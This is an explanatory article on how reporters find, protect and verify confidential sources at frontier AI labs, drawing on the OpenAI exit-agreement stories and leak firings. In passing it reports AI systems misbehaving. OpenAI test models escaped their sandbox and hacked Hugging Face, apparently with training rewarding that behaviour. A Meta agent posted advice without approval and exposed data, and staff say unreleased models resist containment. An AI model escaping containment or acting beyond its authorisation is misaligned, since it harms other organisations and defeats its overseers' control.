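# How journalists build confidential sources inside AI labs

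## Why reporters need sources inside AI labs, and how they find them

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies largely choose what to publish about how their models behave in testing, what goes wrong and how much money comes in. Reporters get some of the unpublished information from insider sources, who are current or former employees or other people with first-hand access. Many are confidential sources, meaning the reporter knows who they are and has promised not to name them.

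In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information from a chat room where employees discussed AI technology. Management told staff at an all-hands meeting that April but decided not to tell the public. Outsiders learned of the breach in July 2024, after several people described it to The New York Times, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident*. The hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and trains its models, so keeping quiet may have been defensible, but nobody outside the company could judge that for more than a year.

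OpenAI was more forthcoming about a worse incident in July 2026, but insiders still added a good deal to its account. On July 21 the company announced that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion a week earlier without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By July 24 executives at other AI companies were pressing for more information, according to Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). People familiar with the investigation then told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed its agent's dayslong hack, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning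 shot* (2026). On August 26 OpenAI published a fuller report, which described warning signs from weeks before the breach and evidence that training may have inadvertently rewarded some of the behavior behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July the claim that OpenAI had missed the hack rested on unnamed sources, though the sequence doesn't prove that their leaks prompted the report.

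Reporters can sometimes test a product from outside instead of relying on insiders. The data journalist Surya Mattu and colleagues at The Markup, a technology newsroom, built a browser and recruited volunteers to record what Facebook was amplifying in their feeds, according to the National Press Foundation's *One Reporter's Advice* (2022). This approach only works for products the public can use. Axios reported that the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion was a research model that OpenAI had kept internal, so volunteers could not have tested it.

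Reporters also need inside sources for financial and business information. A privately held company generally doesn't have to publish quarterly accounts, so figures such as OpenAI's revenue of nearly $6 billion in one quarter first appear as exclusives in The Information, a subscription news site about the technology business. Companies are also less likely to publicize a missed target than a milestone. In July 2026 The Information reported, citing information OpenAI had shared internally, that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, seven months later than the company had planned.

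People often use "whistleblowing" for three acts with different consequences, though the same person may do all three at different times. An employee who talks to a reporter leaves the reporter and an editor to decide whether to publish the information. An employee who reports to an authority complains to a regulator, a prosecutor or another body with power to investigate, and the public may never learn of the complaint. Whistleblower protection, the law against retaliating for such reports, applies mainly to this route, and a call to a reporter does not bring the same protection. An employee who goes public by name gives up anonymity but controls the wording. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies did this on July 28, 2026, when they signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The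 signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Signing the letter did not require anyone to disclose confidential information.

### Ground rules

Before a source says anything of substance, the source and the reporter should settle what the reporter may do with it. Three phrases cover most arrangements, and reporters do not all mean the same thing by them. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, publishes his own definitions in his *Source FAQ*:

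- On the record: he may publish anything the source tells or shows him, with the source's name or title.
- On background: he may quote or paraphrase, but without the name, under a description that the two of them agree on at the start ("a senior executive who was briefed on its contents" is his example).
- Off the record: he may use what he hears as general context for his reporting, but he will not publish it or quote the source, even anonymously.

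Journalists generally assume, Roose adds, that everything is on the record until both sides have agreed otherwise.

That default surprises some sources. Suppose an engineer at a lab calls a reporter and says, "One of our models was outside its sandbox for three days and nobody noticed," then adds, "That's off the record, obviously." The reporter has agreed to nothing, and by the usual convention can print the sentence with the engineer's name on it. A reporter who hopes for a second call will probably let the engineer change the terms, but doesn't have to. Suppose instead the engineer first asks, "Can we do this off the record?" and the reporter answers, "Sure." They have agreed on a phrase but may understand it differently. The reporter may take it as permission to confirm the tip with two of the engineer's colleagues and publish it on their word, while the engineer thought it would go no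 further. If only six people knew about the three days, the engineer would then be one of six suspects in a leak inquiry.

Half a minute at the start would have prevented both outcomes. The engineer could have said, "You can use what I tell you, but not my name or my team. Call me a person familiar with the testing. Please paraphrase me rather than quote me, and don't tell anyone we spoke. Is that all right?" and then waited for a yes. It is easier to get the terms right by saying who may learn what than by using the jargon.

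The wording of the attribution is worth negotiating. "A person familiar with the matter" could be almost anybody, so it protects the source well but does little to persuade readers. "Someone who was in the room" is more persuasive but leaves far fewer suspects. The engineer's last request matters too, because ground rules cover what the reporter publishes but not what the reporter tells other people. In her column *Meet The Information Reporters*, The Information's founder, Jessica Lessin, told subscribers that reporters are happy to share information they have confirmed but may not have written up, and that subscribers and reporters exchange a surprising volume of private messages. Nothing in her column suggests that reporters share sources' names, but an unpublished fact may not stay with the reporter who heard it.

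Under Times rules, Roose does not pay for interviews or let sources approve or edit their quotes. Other newsrooms' policies on quote approval vary, so a source who cares about it has to ask.

### Finding sources and keeping them

The Information is a useful example because its business depends so heavily on sourcing. Lessin founded it in late 2013 and still owns it, without venture capital or a corporate parent, according to the site's *About Us* page. It publishes only stories with exclusive information and does not rewrite press releases, according to an old recruitment notice for a reporter to cover Facebook and Alphabet. The notice presents this as freedom for reporters to leave the office and meet people, since they have no announcements to write up. But a reporter with no sources has nothing to publish. The notice assigns one person to both companies and asks for "deep sourcing". Someone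 who covers the same two firms for years learns who works on what, who has fallen out with whom, and which rumors keep coming back.

Reporters first have to decide whom to approach. People who recently left a lab are the obvious candidates, since they know the projects and the people and no longer have a job there to lose. But their knowledge soon goes out of date, and some have signed exit agreements that restrict what they may say, as Kelsey Piper reported about OpenAI for Vox in 2024. Researchers still at the lab know more, though they also risk more by talking. They are easy to find because their names are on papers and they go to conferences. Investors see financial figures when a lab raises money. Suppliers and contractors are easy to overlook, but they can know about a lab's business too. For example, people at both companies knew about the talks described in The Information's *Anthropic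 in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* covered the labs through a company that sells to them.

Reporters' earlier careers help them find sources. Stephanie Palazzolo, who writes The Information's daily AI newsletter, was a technology investment banker at Morgan Stanley before she became a journalist. Her colleague Rocket Drew worked at MATS, a mentorship program for AI safety researchers, and at the trading firm Jane Street, according to their staff profiles. Each probably started with contacts that most reporters would need years to build, Palazzolo among dealmakers and Drew among people worried about AI safety. Both profiles also list a contact on Signal, the encrypted messaging app, so strangers can reach them without going through a switchboard or a company email account.

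The first message should ask for little. It should give the reporter's name and outlet, the subject, the reason for choosing this person, and an offer of terms. The National Press Foundation piece recommends offering the first interview off the record. The reporter gives up the right to print anything from that conversation, but the person has now had one harmless talk with a journalist. A lab employee who has been told not to speak to the press may not consider any other first step. The reporter can ask later to move particular points onto background.

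Most of the conversations that follow are routine. Lessin says her reporters make hundreds of phone calls a week, too many for each to yield a secret. On a typical call, a reporter might ask a researcher how two training methods differ, what people in the field thought of a new paper, or who is hiring. The source can answer these questions without betraying anyone. The reporter learns enough to recognize a surprising fact later, and the source learns whether the reporter understands the subject and keeps small promises.

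Reporters also need sources to check small facts, such as whether a team moved, who now reports to whom, or whether a meeting was on Tuesday or Wednesday. A source who wouldn't volunteer a story will often correct a mistake. The Information sells some of what it learns this way, since its subscriptions include organization charts of technology companies, which can also serve as lists of people to call. A reporter with half a tip may ask "Why did she fire them?" without knowing whether she fired anybody, and a source who starts explaining has confirmed it. The reporter may also drop a question the source has dodged, then ask it again ten minutes later in other words. A source reveals less by saying "I won't discuss that" than by cleverly evading the question.

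After publication, the reporter goes back to sources to ask what the story got wrong and how people inside the lab took it. This is partly courtesy and partly the start of the next story, because a published piece prompts people to come forward if they think it was unfair or know the part it missed. Sources who see themselves described in print exactly as agreed also have better evidence of the reporter's reliability than any assurance.

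In March 2026, Jyoti Mann's exclusive *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* drew on internal communications and an incident report from Meta, which builds its own AI models. An engineer had used an in-house AI agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. After a second employee followed the advice, employees could see sensitive company and user data without authorization for nearly two hours. Meta graded the event Sev 1, its second-highest level of severity, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident and told The Information that no user data had been mishandled. The OECD then listed the incident in a public register of AI incidents as *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data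 Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). Without the leaked report, the incident would probably have stayed internal to Meta.

The other exclusive concerned the Hugging Face hack. Some commentators had taken OpenAI's announcement for a boast, reasoning that a lab advertises how good its model is by disclosing that it broke out and hacked another company. Two days later, Holmes, Drew and Efrati reported in *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face AI Hack Spooked Employees* (2026) that multiple people at OpenAI described the firm as shocked and unsettled. This is weaker material than Mann's, because a company can confirm or deny an incident report's record of what happened and when, whereas "shocked" is how people described a mood they shared. It was still news, because it contradicted the commentators' reading, which outsiders had no other way to check.

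### Why insiders talk

A working AI reporter tried to list sources' motives in *Why Talk to Journalists*, a forum post for people in AI safety. Another journalist, baffled by how much people give away, had told the reporter that "no reasonable person would do this." The reporter wrote that some sources want attention for themselves or their work, or enjoy the status. Some trade gossip and tips. Others want to steer coverage, which can include slandering a competitor, or to feel some power over a boss. For a few, talking is a kind of therapy. Some feel obliged to inform the public, or just to be polite to someone who has phoned for help.

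A commenter found the reporter's list of motives unsettling and too cynical. The commenter argued that most people care about the public good and will make small sacrifices for it, so a sense of duty explains why sources talk, but the reporter had treated it as one oddity among several. The reporter conceded that some sources act from altruism and attributed the tone to journalists' general cynicism. The commenter has a point about lab employees. Someone with a well-paid job and a large holding of company shares risks a lot by calling a reporter, and gossip seems a weak reason to do it. But the reporter has talked to the sources, and mixed motives are probably the normal case.

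Motive matters to the person deciding what to print mainly as a guide to where the account is likely to be wrong. A vain source who likes being the one who knows will pass on lunch-table talk as if it came from the meeting, so the reporter has to ask every time how they know. People with a grievance often have accurate facts and good documents, since they have been collecting both for their own dispute. But they leave out whatever makes the manager's decision look reasonable, and the reporter needs to get that from someone who got on with the same manager. A rival, or an investor in a rival, may know very little firsthand, so their tip is best used as a reason to call somebody else. Duty is the most attractive motive, but it can also distort an account. A safety researcher who is frightened by a test result may be honest about the result and wrong about how the rest of the company responded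 to it.

Dick Tofel, a former president of the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, recommends the blunter test of asking who benefits in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Problems for sources*. His example is the American grand jury, which meets in secret to decide on criminal charges. A prosecutor who reveals its proceedings commits a serious crime, but a witness is free to talk. In his experience, the vast majority of stories about those proceedings that can be traced come from witnesses and from defense lawyers who have spoken with them. So it helps to ask who is free to speak as well as who gains. At a lab, the executives who would order a leak inquiry are among those with the least to fear from it, and a story attributed to people familiar with the company's thinking may be one the company wanted out.

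In the Hugging Face stories, reports that OpenAI's staff were shocked helped the company somewhat, because they countered the accusation that it was showing off. The account given to Reuters, that OpenAI had not noticed the hack, did not help it. Whether a leak helps the company doesn't settle whether the leak is true, but readers should want more corroboration when it does help.

### The advice not to talk

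Many people who work on AI safety have heard that they should avoid reporters altogether. Part of this advice comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from which many people in the field came. *Revisiting EA's media policy* describes how people at a hotel used by the movement turned a journalist away at the front door. He wrote his article anyway, and the essayist suspects it was thinner and less friendly as a result. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, had published articles advising against engaging with journalists, though the people at the door knew of no pressure from it.

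Nathan Young, who has had about ten conversations with reporters and been quoted in about five articles, makes a fuller case for distrust in *Advice for journalists*. His main complaint is that reporters by default claim the right to repeat a private remark to hundreds of thousands of people under the speaker's name, when friends would ask before repeating it to strangers. He also recalls several misleading headlines and, vaguely by his own account, two badly mangled quotes. So he asks for everything to be off the record with a veto over each quote, and he gives quotes only to reporters who will take responsibility for the headline. He has tried the headline condition twice, and one reporter accepted it while the other refused.

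Those terms may suit an outside expert whom a reporter can replace. They would rule out Roose, who cannot offer quote approval. One commenter objected that nobody could report on the world's most powerful organizations while checking every quote with them. Another replied that the important stories come less from slips in interviews than from reporters' strong relationships with insiders who want a problem exposed. Representing those insiders accurately matters a great deal, the commenter added, because a company can use any error to explain away the problem. Both can be right, since the executive under scrutiny and the engineer who raised the alarm are in very different positions.

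Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, has had the opposite experience. In *Talking to journalists* she says she has spoken to perhaps hundreds of journalists, in a relaxed way and without much of an agenda, and can think of maybe two cases where the coverage felt unfair. She doesn't recommend her approach to others because she doesn't know why it works for her. Perhaps she expects less from a summary, minds a bad article less, or is likable. She adds that things might be different if she had more information she really needed to hide. Lab employees do have such information, so her experience, though much longer than Young's, applies to them only in part.

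*Why Talk to Journalists* makes the strategic case for speaking to reporters. It argues that people who want companies, lawmakers or the public to act on AI risk need them to hear about it, and that silence leaves the discussion to corporate press officers and people who think the risks are nonsense. It also argues that a single quote can change a story, citing a CNN report on a suicide involving ChatGPT in which a former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously for fear of retaliation, connected the death to the race between AI companies. The post says that misquotation is less common than people fear, that sources can choose experienced beat reporters, and that an article with one garbled quote may still be better than the same article without the source. *Read more news*, an earlier piece by the same writer, argues that even if journalists contributed only noise, their stories would still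 carry information from the people they talk to.

Tofel's question applies here too, since a reporter who urges potential sources to talk to the press benefits if they do. The claim about misquotation is one reporter's impression, and a low error rate would be little comfort to a source misquoted on the point that mattered. The post is most persuasive when it addresses lab employees. Some safety-minded people justify taking a job at a lab partly by the thought that they could blow the whistle if necessary. The writer says that whistleblowing is very hard, and harder still for someone who has never spoken to a journalist. The post suggests that employees practice now on low-stakes subjects and get to know one reporter.

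Young and Grace disagree mostly about the risk of being misrepresented, which is an outside expert's worry. A lab employee worries more that the company will find out and fire them, and even a practice call leaves a trace. That is a strong reason to be careful about the terms of a conversation and the channel used for it, but a weaker reason never to call, because an employee who has avoided reporters for years and then finds something serious will have to choose one in a hurry.

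## From a confidential tip to a published story, and what such stories have changed

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper published two stories in Vox about the papers that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Within a week OpenAI had apologized, changed the papers and released most of its former staff from a promise never to criticize it. Few insider stories about a frontier lab have had such a quick and visible result. Piper has also described how she reported the stories, from the first rumor onward.

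### From rumor to evidence

Piper had heard years earlier that people leaving OpenAI had to sign a nondisparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticizing the other party, even truthfully. She told Patrick McKenzie in the podcast interview *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper* that this alone was not much of a story. Companies often offer departing staff severance pay in return for such a promise, and a well-paid AI researcher can turn the money down. But when Piper investigated, she learned that OpenAI had told departing employees it would cancel their vested equity, which they had already earned, if they didn't sign.

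Startups pay much of an employee's compensation in equity, a share in the company that the employee earns over several years. People in the industry think of vested equity as theirs, like salary already paid. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion at the time and occasionally held tender offers, in which current and former staff could sell their equity to investors. For some staff, refusing to sign meant risking millions of dollars.

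Piper's first story, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), reported that the agreement banned criticism for life. Signers also couldn't reveal that it existed, so any signer who confirmed the rumor would be breaking the contract. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit without signing, said publicly that he had to give up what would probably have been a huge sum.

Piper reported in Vox the following week that OpenAI's separation letter gave people 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose their equity. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review it, a company representative wrote back insisting on the seven days. Another employee wanted two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity."

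Piper could quote those replies because the employees had insisted on email. OpenAI's human resources staff encouraged people to discuss the matter by phone, but some said they would rather do it in writing, listed the clauses they objected to, and offered to sign a version without them. The emails preserved the wording, date and sender of each reply. If they had taken the call, Piper would have had only a former employee's memory of a threat, and the company could have replied that someone had merely explained the options.

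Reading both versions of the documents also let Piper see that OpenAI had changed tactics. After one former employee refused the first agreement and sought legal advice, OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel his equity and warned instead, in the next set of documents, that he would be shut out of future tender offers. Equity that its owner can't sell isn't worth much, but OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had taken nothing away.

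### The request for comment

Before publishing, a reporter normally sends the company a request for comment, which sets out what the story will allege and asks for a reply. Some reporters say only that they have some reporting and would like to talk. Piper told OpenAI exactly what she had: employees were hearing that they would lose vested equity unless they signed a secret nondisparagement agreement. She asked to see the agreement, without much hope of getting it.

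Being this specific gives the company a fair chance to correct a mistake. It also protects the reporter, since a company that can show a claim is false has a strong reason to do so before publication. But the company learns what the reporter has, and can start looking for the source or give its own version to another outlet first.

OpenAI didn't answer. A press office may ignore true and false stories alike, so the silence didn't confirm the story, and the documents had to support it on their own. Piper thinks that five years earlier she would more likely have received an off-the-record reply, and that OpenAI might have corrected the policy before the story ran. McKenzie, who once worked in communications at the payments company Stripe, said companies used to ask reporters for a week or two, fix the problem, and then supply a statement admitting the mistake. Piper said reporters can still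 sometimes wait, but it is harder when other outlets are chasing the story or the sources may go public themselves.

The first story ran on Friday, May 17, three days after the resignations of OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the safety researcher Jan Leike had left people guessing. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had never canceled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. Sources told Piper that this was a change of policy as they understood it. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

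The denial also didn't address Piper's main point, that people could lose their equity. Such a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. On Saturday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about canceling equity. He apologized and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

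### What the signatures proved

Piper's second story, on May 22, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement. The most awkward papers were the incorporation documents for the company that handled OpenAI's equity, which gave it broad powers to take equity back or block its sale. OpenAI had cited these documents as the source of its authority, so Piper read them through to the signature page and found that all three signatures, dated April 10, 2023, were Altman's.

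Piper wrote that the documents complicated the executives' claim not to have known. Gizmodo reported that they suggested Altman did know. Piper's wording is better supported, because a chief executive signs many long documents prepared by lawyers, and his signature makes him responsible for a clause without showing that he read it. Piper asked OpenAI how the passages could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge. The company didn't answer directly, though Kwon said it was sorry for the distress it had caused.

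### What OpenAI changed, and why

OpenAI went well beyond Altman's first apology that same day. It told Vox it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, release former employees from existing ones and contact them to say so. Altman, Kwon and Lightcap also took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). In its message to former employees on May 23, OpenAI promised not to cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

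The next day Jacob Hilton, a former employee, wrote under his own name that he had signed only to avoid losing his equity, a disclosure the secrecy clause would have forbidden. Fortune (2024) quoted his post.

Piper noted that the release did not cover agreements in which the nondisparagement promise was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the other person. Senior people are more likely to negotiate terms like that, so the release may have excluded some of those with the most to tell. Piper also pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to keep tender offers open to people who refused to sign or who criticized it. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change.

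It is unclear how much of this the stories caused. In a message to staff that someone leaked to Piper, Kwon wrote that the equity provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. If that is right, OpenAI might have dropped the threat from future exit papers anyway, and the reporting only sped up the change. But the only evidence for when the team caught it is the company's own account, and OpenAI didn't mention a fix when Piper wrote to it before publication. The team may also have noticed the provision because departing employees were already disputing it. In that case, some of the same people may have started the correction from inside and then helped expose the practice.

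There is a much stronger case that the reporting led OpenAI to release former staff from the ban on criticizing the company. Altman's first apology dealt with equity, and critics complained that it did too little for people who had already signed. Four days later, when the second story was out and OpenAI's own employees were asking questions, the company promised to free those people from the ban. Something else could have prompted the promise, but the stories are by far the most likely cause.

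### How reporters check a tip

Few tips come with a document, such as a contract, to support them. Suppose an employee tells a reporter that an executive overruled a lab's safety team to launch a model on time. If the employee was in the meeting where this happened, the reporter can ask who objected and how the executive answered.

If three colleagues then confirm the story, the reporter has to find out how each of them knows, because all three may have heard it from the first employee, in which case the reporter still has only one source. Two people who were both at the meeting and don't much like each other make a stronger case. An email written that evening is better still, because its author described the meeting before anyone had a reason to change the account.

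Leaked documents also need checking, because a page may be a draft, a forgery, or part of an exchange that reads differently in full. Piper had documents from more than one former employee and could compare them with OpenAI's emails. She also asked four experts in employment and labor law whether the terms were normal, and one called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual." Vox published key documents alongside the story so readers could check her summary against them.

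In describing her sources, Piper had to weigh persuading readers against protecting the people she quoted. She called one man a former employee who had refused the first agreement and received a second. Readers could tell how he knew, but the description could also have identified him to OpenAI, which presumably knew who had been sent a second agreement. She also quoted "a source close to the company." The vagueness mattered less because that person was giving an opinion about documents readers could see for themselves.

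### Named critics, and a hundred interviews

Named sources can still make vague allegations. On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. In an accompanying New York Times story, Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a person can. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found only one specific complaint from him in that story. He said that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time.

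Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, was sympathetic but complained that such letters rarely connect general alarm to particular products or decisions. It gave the signers' explanation that their contracts prevented them from saying more. That explanation is plausible because, although OpenAI had just lifted most of its bans on criticism, a person free to criticize a company may still have to keep its confidential information secret.

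Readers could check who Kokotajlo was, and the Vox documents showed that OpenAI had pressed people to keep quiet, but readers had no way to check whether the company was reckless. To check the Bing claim, they would have needed to know which test Microsoft had skipped, who had required it, and when the model was released. An anonymous employee with the launch records could have told them more than a named one reporting what colleagues believed.

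Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had far more time and material for their investigation of Altman, which The New Yorker published in April 2026. It looked closely at why OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023 and how he returned within days. Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that they had worked on it for a year and a half and interviewed well over a hundred people. They also obtained the memos about Altman that Sutskever had compiled for the board. Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had found no single piece of conclusive evidence. The case against Altman rested on many smaller episodes in which people said he had misled them.

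Sources were wary of being quoted at first, but the time helped, and by the end some critics were speaking by name, including Sue Yoon, a former board member. The time also let Farrow spend many hours on the phone with Altman, and he left out some material when Altman persuaded him that it would be sensational even if true. *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman*, on the blog Pixel Envy, judged the allegations carefully weighed but observed that Altman couldn't seem to remember much when confronted with them. That gives readers less to go on than a denial or an explanation would.

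The hundred interviews aren't all independent evidence, though. Farrow said that after people left a room with Altman, his honesty was almost all they could talk about. People who discuss a colleague that much hear one another's stories, and may start to interpret ambiguous moments the same way. In one anecdote, Altman apparently claimed to be a champion ping-pong player, then turned out to be among the worst in the office. He says he was probably joking. Sutskever's memos are useful here because he compiled them before the firing, so later retellings couldn't have shaped them. But he was building a case against Altman, so the memos are a critic's evidence.

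The article's account of an outside inquiry is easier to test. When Altman returned, the departing board members insisted on an investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. OpenAI published only a press release of about 800 words. Farrow and Marantz reported that the firm delivered its findings orally and wrote no report. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who later joined the board had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that a lie, although Farrow said Altman might have been misinformed. Readers can check how little OpenAI published, but only the directors and others involved can confirm who heard the briefing. They could publicly contradict the claim if it were wrong.

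The Vox stories identified specific contract terms that OpenAI could delete, but a company can't resolve doubts about its chief executive's honesty by amending a contract. In an interview with The Verge a week after publication, Farrow said he was encouraged that people were talking more openly about oversight, but he didn't name any change OpenAI had made in response.

### What two dozen unnamed sources can establish

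On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some wanted the companies to keep future models in-house, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. Employees also said they feared executives would put profit before safety.

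Anthropic had itself disclosed part of this in August. It had an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company used the model heavily for coding and other work and had no plans to release it. But Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to sell, and as a smaller step forward than an earlier jump between its models. The disclosure confirms that Anthropic had a stronger model in-house, but not that the company held it back because it was dangerous, or that the models Mills's sources had in mind were far more powerful than the public ones.

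The word "many" is harder to check. Two dozen people is a lot of sources for a news story but a small fraction of the staff of two large companies. Mills did not say how many worked at each, and some of the people who described the debates to her were outside both. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter about safety. The interviews are therefore good evidence that serious people inside the labs hold these fears, but weak evidence of how common the fears are. An anonymous staff survey would measure that better than another dozen interviews.

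The claim about containment needs different evidence, namely which model escaped which restrictions, under what conditions, and how often. "Difficult, if not impossible" could describe a model that repeatedly broke out of a well-built test environment, or one that researchers had deliberately given an easy way out. Sources may withhold these details to avoid being identified, but without them the reader can't tell which happened.

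Neither company's reply, as Mills reported it, disputed that employees had these fears. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, to allow more security work on a recent model. Outsiders can watch for delayed releases, but they will struggle to tell whether a model is late because it is unsafe or unfinished.

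## Risks to sources, and what reporters and the law can do about them

A source takes a risk by talking to a reporter. Lab employees typically sign a nondisclosure agreement, a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information and often outlasts the job. Describing an unreleased model to a reporter will probably breach it, even if the reporter publishes nothing.

Sources can lose a lot of money. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Current employees may have more to lose, because they normally forfeit unvested equity when their job ends.

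### Two sets of dismissals

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, attributed news of the firings to one person with knowledge of the situation. Silicon UK reported that the firings followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

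Aschenbrenner gave his own account that June, saying he had written a memo criticizing OpenAI's cybersecurity and shared it with the board after a major security incident. As thezvi summarizes it in *OpenAI #8*, the company reprimanded him for going to the board and then looked for a reason to fire him, though thezvi cautions that this is only one side of the story. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, a lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing when the board fired Altman. He was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return.

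He said the alleged leak was a planning document on AI safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI considered its timeline for advanced AI confidential, but he said the company had already published much the same one. OpenAI told The New York Times that July that his security concerns had not led to his departure. If he described the lawyer's questions accurately, the inquiry was partly about loyalty, but that doesn't show he followed the rules on sharing documents.

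In the fall of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, over their handling of sensitive information. They allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organization rather than the press, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach.

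OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons and did not link the firings to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). After the three published a letter about their dismissals, OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

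Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and IT never removed it even though she had asked. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three deny leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which published a story on the subject in September.

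Korbak and Wang say they received quite different explanations, so one of them could be right about their own case and the other wrong. To judge Korbak's case, outsiders would need to see what OpenAI's rules allowed him to tell METR and what he told it. The three say the firings have made colleagues afraid to speak. That is plausible whoever is right, because employees who can't tell which rule someone broke will tend to avoid anything similar.

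Neither case is a known example of a lab firing someone for talking to a reporter. But an employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outside researchers is unlikely to expect more leniency for talking to a reporter at The Information.

### How companies identify sources

A company investigating a leak can start with its own records. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when a news story about OpenAI's internal operations appears, the company's security team feeds the text into a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The system finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The article is based on a report in The Information that relied on one source, and it is unclear whether the method has caught anybody. Reporters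 should still assume that a lab will compare every sentence they publish with its files.

**Work devices and accounts.** Large employers often log what staff do on company equipment and networks, so even opening a newspaper's tip page at work can leave a record. Freedom of the Press Foundation advises sources to keep all contact with reporters off devices and networks their employer controls. The Intercept warns in its guide for government whistleblowers that a personal phone is no safer if it has the employer's management software on it. Reporters shouldn't email a source's lab address or ask a source to look something up on a work laptop during a call.

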